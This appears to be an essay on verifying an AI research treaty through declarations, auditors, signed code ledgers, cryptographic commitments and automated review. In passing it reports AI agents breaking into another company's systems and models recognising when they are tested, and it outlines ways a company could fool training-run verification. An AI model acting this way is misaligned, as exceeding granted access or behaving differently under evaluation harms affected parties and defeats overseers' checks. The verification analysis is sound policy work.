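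MIRI's draft would also let inspectors monitor the employment of people who used to do restricted research. The version on If Anyone Builds It adds their "whereabouts", which is far more intrusive. A declaration regime would have little need for either, since the research would be legal and the company could list who works on it.

Whistleblowers can reveal a project that no inspector knew to ask about. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty that only required declarations might not produce large fines to share with informants, so it would need another way to fund rewards.

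### Auditors inside the companies

An embedded auditor works at the company full time. Scher cites the precedent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor who attended planning meetings would hear about a project when it began. She could then check whether it appeared in the next declaration and whether the description matched the team's work.

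AI developers already have disputes with the outside experts who assess the safety of their models, and treaty auditors would probably face the same ones. RBC-Ukraine, citing Reuters, reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a say over what these experts publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, although it says the evaluators choose their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI usually removes confidential information from reports. It also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face incident, in which its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. The researchers said their main findings survived. More than 200 scientists have signed an open letter calling for independent assessments.

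An auditor checking a declaration would need to report much less than a safety evaluator. For example, the auditor could report that "the declaration omits one project on reinforcement learning at this site", which reveals almost nothing technical. But the auditor would be of little use if the company could edit that sentence.

### Records, code and tests of models

Scher thinks letting inspectors request records would be easier to introduce than auditors, but would provide weaker evidence. A company would keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of its computer use, and give inspectors the ones they asked for. Inspectors could learn from the logs, for instance, that a project declared as a small feasibility study had used a tenth of the company's chips. They could also compare the records with the company's released products. As an alternative, Scher mentions a cryptographically signed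 ledger of the company's code, which inspectors could later use to confirm which version existed on a given date and that nobody had altered it since.

MIRI's draft would also require reviews of the code for large training runs, where inspectors would look for new methods when a developer uses them rather than during the research. Scher counts these reviews among the most valuable mechanisms because they could keep the results of secret research off the largest computers.

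Under a duty to declare, inspectors could ask which declared project had produced each new method in the code. If Ruritania's developer used the optimizer from the port city, the claim that nobody planned to use it would be hard to defend. A method might still have an innocent origin, since companies also adopt ideas from published papers. The review would not cover training on unmonitored computers, and Scher warns that improvements in training data could be hard to detect.

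Evaluations are the least direct check. If a model performs much better than its developer's declared research and computing power would suggest, some research may be missing from the declaration. This check works best during a halt, when models should not be improving. Under a declaration regime, improvement is expected, so inspectors would have to judge how much of it the declared research and computing power could explain. Scher notes that the field has no strong basis for predicting a model's capabilities from its inputs. Published estimates of efficiency progress range from 1.57-fold to 60-fold a year, so almost any gain could be explained without undeclared research.

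Inspectors would also need access to unreleased models. Freedom Bunker, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more capable than any they have made public. Tests of public models would reveal those gains late, if at all. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, which makes their scores less reliable. Scher concludes that an unexpected score can show only that further investigation is needed.

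### How many people can do frontier research?

Interviews and auditors are practical only if there are few enough people to follow. Scher and colleagues estimated that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff by counting the contributors that six developers had named.

| Model | Named contributors |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 559 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 470 |
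| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 177 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 168 |
| Total | 2,708 |

The estimate roughly doubles the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough detail. The result is reasonable only as an order of magnitude, because companies decide whom to credit.

The number of people who are hard to replace may be far smaller. Scher and colleagues report a common belief that it is in the hundreds. In 2025 David Luan, who led Amazon's laboratory for general AI, said the number of people he would trust with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model was "sub-150". This is one executive's opinion about who can lead such work, and it leaves out others who could contribute a useful idea. Tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, but Scher and colleagues consider tens of thousands a reasonable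 estimate of those relevant to frontier development. An inspectorate could interview a sample of them and keep track of the most important few hundred.

Automation weakens this check. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy, and that the copies are much harder to detect than human researchers. A project run mostly by AI agents would have fewer employees to interview, fewer potential whistleblowers and fewer authors whose careers an analyst could follow. Outsiders might also not see the agents' work. Of 20 AI researchers who gave a clear view in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. However, inspectors could monitor AI agents far more closely than people, with fewer legal and moral objections.

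### Secret data centres

Scher concludes that the hardest problem is that there may be data centres inspectors do not know about. A secret project could use one both to test ideas and to run AI systems that generate new ones. Such a project needs human experts as well as chips, which gives inspectors two things to look for, but it will need only chips once AI can do most of the research.

How hard a data centre is to find depends on its size. Scher and colleagues think those with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their buildings and electricity use, and that intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A site could therefore be big enough to develop a new training method and still go undetected, though one big enough to train a frontier model would probably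 be found.

Checks on declared companies would not reveal an undeclared site. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects, and is unsure how easily countries could verify restrictions on research.

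## Could AI research be declared without giving it away?

A state can tell the IAEA that a laboratory is developing a centrifuge rotor from carbon composite without helping anyone build one. Building one takes exact dimensions, manufacturing skill and years of failed tests, which a one-paragraph description can't convey. An AI advance may be a single idea that an engineer at another company could try the same afternoon, so describing the project could give away the whole secret. Scher writes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and therefore hard to secure.

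Some AI research is more like centrifuge work. If a company spends a year cleaning text or building thousands of training environments, a rival who hears about it still has to do the same work. New training methods would be harder to declare without giving them away.

### One project, three entries

Suppose Ruritania's frontier developer finds that a model learns faster if it reads every document twice, the second time with the paragraphs in reverse order. (The method is invented and probably wouldn't work.) The vaguest entry might be:

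> Research on artificial intelligence at a private company. Continuing.

A competitor learns nothing from this, but neither does an inspector. A more useful entry would be:

> Project 14 is pre-training research for a covered model. It is based at the company's Harbour Street laboratory, with experiments at the Northfield data centre. The project aims to reduce the computation needed for pre-training and has a computing budget of 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP. It began in March and is due to end in December.

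An inspector can compare this with the data centre's logs, the people who work at Harbour Street and the methods in the company's next model. A competitor learns that the company is spending a fair amount on cheaper pre-training, which it would have assumed of any frontier developer. The most specific version adds two sentences:

> In the "reversed second pass" method, the model reads each document twice, the second time with its paragraphs in reverse order. In tests with 3 × 10²² FLOP, this reduced the computation needed by 30 percent.

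The inspector gains only the ability to recognise the method if it turns up in a model whose declaration doesn't mention it. The competitor gets the idea and evidence that it works, possibly from the title alone.

Even a hint in a declaration could save a rival much of the cost of testing ideas. As a rough illustration, suppose a rival has 1,000 untested ideas for cheaper pre-training, 50 of them about the order of the training text. At the H100 rental price used earlier, a test with 3 × 10²² FLOP costs about $52,000, so testing all 1,000 would cost about $52 million. If the declaration mentioned "data ordering", the rival could test just those 50 for about $2.6 million. If it gave the method, the rival would need only one test.

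The middle version therefore seems about right for most projects. It can still reveal something over time, because a hundredfold budget increase between two annual updates suggests that the early tests went well. Reporting budgets in wide bands would make such increases harder to see. Projects should have numbers instead of names, since engineers tend to name projects after the idea.

### Filing a fingerprint of the full description

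The company could also write the specific version, keep it, and file only a cryptographic commitment to it. Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed this for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). North Korea might refuse to hand over a list of its nuclear sites because the list could guide an attack.

The company adds a long random number to its document and puts both through a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint:

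> fingerprint = H(random number, document)

The company files the fingerprint with the middle version of the entry. If inspectors later question the project, the company shows them the document and the random number, and they recalculate the fingerprint to check that it matches. Changing a single comma in the document would produce a different fingerprint. With a modern 256-bit hash, finding two documents that share a fingerprint by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

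The random number matters more for AI than for a list of missile sites, because the secret is so short. Without the number, a rival could write out a thousand likely one-sentence ideas, calculate their fingerprints and look for a match.

A commitment shows that the document existed by the filing date. Philippe and colleagues also include a random number from the inspectors, which shows that the state made the commitment after receiving it. They then build a tree by hashing the fingerprints in pairs, hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint remains. The state can open one entry and prove that it belongs to the tree without revealing the others. It can also open an entry in layers, so a company could show the location and purpose first, and the method only if doubts remained.

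None of this proves that the document is true or that the company has listed every project. For North Korea, Philippe and colleagues suggest dividing the map into 151,200 grid points and committing to an answer for each, including "nothing here". If American intelligence suspected a site, North Korea could prove whether it had declared one at that point. If it hadn't, inspectors would have to visit.

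Research ideas can't be laid out on a map, but a record of computing time could serve the same purpose. A company with 200 clusters of chips could submit 10,400 sealed answers a year, one for each cluster and week, stating which projects used that cluster. The company could not change the answers later. Inspectors could pick a cluster and a week at random and ask the company to unseal that answer. It would reveal any undeclared project that used those declared chips that week, provided that the company had not falsified its logs.

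Scher describes a cheaper supplement: five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement of compliance. They could also sign a statement that the list of projects is complete. He thinks such statements would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, but an honest company would probably find some forgotten projects while collecting the signatures.

### A signed ledger of code

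A ledger extends the same idea to software. Each time engineers change the training code, the system records a fingerprint of the new version together with the fingerprint of the previous record, and the company signs the result. The inspectorate receives the latest fingerprint every day. If anyone later altered an old version, the fingerprints from that point on would no longer match the inspectorate's copies.

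Git, the tool that most programmers use to track changes, already links versions in this way. It has traditionally used a hash function called SHA-1, but researchers have since produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. Philippe and colleagues would guard against such failures by combining several hash functions, so that the commitment stays secure as long as at least one of them does. Each government could then contribute a function it trusted.

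*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger for model training that protects the integrity of the records but, as the paper states, does not prove that the training computation was correct. Such a ledger could therefore contain code that nobody ran. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes to narrow this gap by recording every step of a training run, including the model's parameters and the data, and letting others challenge individual steps. Much of the design aims to keep that record to a manageable length.

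Inspectors could also repeat parts of a training run. In the method described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), they would pick two consecutive saved versions of a model at random, run the declared code on the declared data starting from the first, and check whether this produces the second. If 5 percent of the segments between saved versions were false, checking 60 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But a cheat could join records from two genuine runs, leaving perhaps one false segment in a thousand, which 60 random checks would find only 6 percent of the time. To catch this, Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that need little computing on every segment.

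The declared code could also be written to deceive, appearing to train a model while copying in numbers worked out beforehand and hidden in the training data. Baker and colleagues propose requiring training code to have a standard structure, so that the model can change only through the small corrections normally made in training. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences, and a clever attack might get past them.

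### Code review that reports only a result

Inspectors would learn more if AI software read the code for them, as Scher suggests. The two sides would first agree on a reviewing AI model and a fixed list of possible findings. The company would load its code, experiment logs and project descriptions into a sealed computer. The model would try to match each new training method to a declared project and output only a finding from the list, such as "one method at Northfield matches no declared project". The computer would then erase its working copy.

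The questions have to be fixed in advance, because even yes-or-no answers can reveal a method. Someone free to choose 20 such questions could in principle distinguish between about a million possibilities. For example, answering "Does the code change the order of paragraphs?" would be very damaging for Ruritania's developer.

Programmers already use AI tools to look for bugs and security flaws, so the reading is the more mature part. Scher questions how inspectors would know that the right review took place every time. The sealed computer is harder still. Scher and Thiergart point to trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that run only approved software and hide its data from the machine's owner. But they warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues instead suggest a small computing cluster that both sides physically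 guard. They also note that the inspectors' model would need protection from theft, since a company that obtained it could practise deceiving it.

They think checks of code and data could strengthen other kinds of verification but could not verify compliance alone. They also suggest that the parties store today's programs securely and review them again when the tools improve, which would suit declarations well. A company that wanted to hide something would have to hide it from tools several years more advanced than the ones it had tested.

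### Reading on site

The simplest option is to let an inspector read the full description of a project in the company's own building, without using a phone or making copies. If she asks about Project 14, the company brings her the document. She checks it against the fingerprint, reads it, compares it with the code or logs if necessary, and leaves with a short statement that both sides have agreed. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors access to records at the sites they visit. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often substitute for technical tools that are not ready.

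Rules against copying protect much less in AI than they do for centrifuges, because an AI idea can be easier to remember. An inspector could forget most of the dimensions in a set of centrifuge drawings by evening, but she would remember an idea like the reversed second pass for years. The choice of reader therefore matters more in AI. The company could reject anyone who had recently worked for a competitor, and readers could agree not to join an AI developer for a few years.

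| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Readiness | Who must trust whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | This document existed by this date | Whether it is true, and whether other projects are missing | The mathematics is in everyday use; the treaty use is a proposal | Almost nobody, if the fingerprint is public |
| Signed ledger | Nobody has changed the recorded code since | Whether the company ran it, or ran other code as well | Ordinary ledgers are ready; proof of training is still research | Inspectors must trust that all the code goes in |
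| Automated review | An agreed reviewer found no mismatch in what it read | Code it never saw, and tricks it missed | Review tools exist; a sealed version for rival states does not | Both sides must trust the model and the hardware |
| On-site reading | A competent person finds that the document fits the entry | Whether the work matched the document | Ready now | The company must trust the reader's discretion |

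States could start with the middle version of the entry, a fingerprint of the full description, and on-site reading when a question arises. Automated review could later replace most of the reading if someone builds a sealed computer that both sides trust.

### Who would hold the declarations?

Countries could file confidential declarations with an international body, as they do with the IAEA. Its analysts could compare declarations from many countries. But the body, with staff from many countries, would also hold descriptions of the world's most valuable AI research in one place. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information and centralise information and power.

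The United States and China could instead exchange declarations directly. Few people would read them, and either side could stop if the other's entries became too vague to be useful. But each government would give its information to the country best able to exploit it, and neither would learn anything about developers in other countries.

Under a third arrangement, companies would file full entries with their own government, which would pass on only summaries, such as the number of projects in each area and how much computation they used. This would reveal the least, but a foreign government would have to trust the summaries.

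Fingerprints make the national option much stronger. Each government could keep the full descriptions and send the international body only a summary and the top fingerprint of its tree, so the body would hold very little worth stealing. If a question arose about one project, the government could open that entry and prove that it had written the entry before the question arose.

Arms-control researchers have proposed similar arrangements for weapons. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes combining commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a state show that its records satisfy a rule without revealing the records. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests that a state could use protected declarations and satellite images to show that some of its missile silos are empty.

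### What states tell each other about biodefence

States already declare one kind of sensitive research to each other. The Biological Weapons Convention permits work on defences such as vaccines and detectors, which can involve the same organisms an attacker would use. Its members have exchanged yearly forms since 1987 to reduce suspicion about this work. According to UNODA's *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015), one form covers national biodefence research programmes. States use another to give the name, location, scope and general description of certain laboratories, which is close to what Article 2.a.(i) requires. The forms are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year.

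Participation was poor for decades. Fewer than half of the members filed returns in any year before 2021, according to Shearer, Potter and colleagues' *BWC confidence-building measures*. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) reports 106 returns in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, about 60 percent of the members. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members had filed for that year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

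All members can normally read the forms, and each state decides whether to publish its own. Shearer and colleagues counted 104 submissions for 2023, of which 31 were public. Belgium and the United States each filed a public version and a restricted one, so both governments already describe the same activities at two levels of detail.

Restricting who can read the declarations has not made them frank, however. Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, most of whom worked on or with national delegations. Interviewees said states were unlikely to report anything incriminating, or anything not already available elsewhere. Members also disagree about whether filing is compulsory. Nobody is responsible for checking the forms for errors or asking about omissions, and the convention's support unit has only four posts. CBW Events reports broad agreement that the forms lack the detail needed to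 assess compliance.

The nuclear clause is backed by a legal obligation and an inspectorate, so the comparison suggests that follow-up questions matter more than secrecy in getting useful declarations. The comparison is only rough, because the biological forms were never meant for verification. Still, several delegations found that they learned about their own country's research by filling in the forms, and declaring AI research would probably have the same benefit.

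The forms are also outdated. Some interviewees said staff numbers and laboratory space reveal less now that researchers can do important work at a much smaller scale. Computing budgets in AI declarations would likewise reveal less as methods improve. Members last revised the biological forms in 2011, and a working group on strengthening the convention ended its August 2026 session with only a brief procedural report (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)). An AI agreement would need an easier way to change its forms.

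### Espionage and trade secrets

A list of projects and addresses would help spies decide where to look. Scher doubts that AI companies' security could withstand attacks by well-resourced states, so the most capable intelligence services may already know more than they would learn from the middle version of an entry. Less capable states and rival companies would gain more.

Commitments add to the risk of theft because they require a company to write a clear and complete account of each secret project. That file would be more convenient to steal than a year of scattered messages and code. The company could keep the accounts offline and describe a method only as fully as it would need to if inspectors asked.

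Companies would also worry that an official might pass their ideas to a favoured domestic rival. A dated fingerprint gives them some protection, because a company could use it to prove that it had an idea before the rival did. That might make commitments attractive even to developers who disliked the rest of the scheme.

### Would declarations encourage a race?

A government that learned of a rival's large project on automating AI research might start its own. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model of competing AI teams to show that the danger could rise as the teams learned more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety.

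Not knowing what a rival has can also cause a race. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States expanded its own programme partly for that reason. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a few such missiles. AI companies already justify their speed by pointing to what competitors might be doing, so accurate information could calm some fears and confirm others.

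The model concerns capabilities, whereas the middle version of an entry describes objectives and leaves out results. If states filed once a year, readers would also see the entry late. Scher guesses that if leading groups kept their methods secret, outsiders relying on open-source work might be only several months behind the frontier. If so, a year-old declaration that a company was working on cheaper pre-training would be unlikely to start a race. A declaration of one enormous new project might start one, and a government could reasonably ask to delay that declaration or limit who could read it.

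### When the declaration itself is dangerous

Some methods would be dangerous no matter who had them. Suppose a team found a way to train a frontier model with a hundredth of the usual computation. An inspectorate would badly want to know, because every threshold in the agreement would be out of date. But even one sentence saying the method existed would tell thousands of researchers that it was worth looking for.

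American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as classified from the moment someone produces it, and Scher cites this as a precedent for controlling research ideas. An AI agreement could set a similar rule for the few projects whose purpose alone would be a dangerous hint. For each one, the state would file the location, the computing budget and a fingerprint, and describe the objective only as "pre-training research". A very small group of officials could learn the size of the gain so they could lower the thresholds.

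The parties could not keep the change secret for long, though. If they suddenly cut a threshold by a factor of 100, any competent researcher would guess why. Regular reviews would help disguise the reason, especially if the parties sometimes lowered thresholds further than published methods required.
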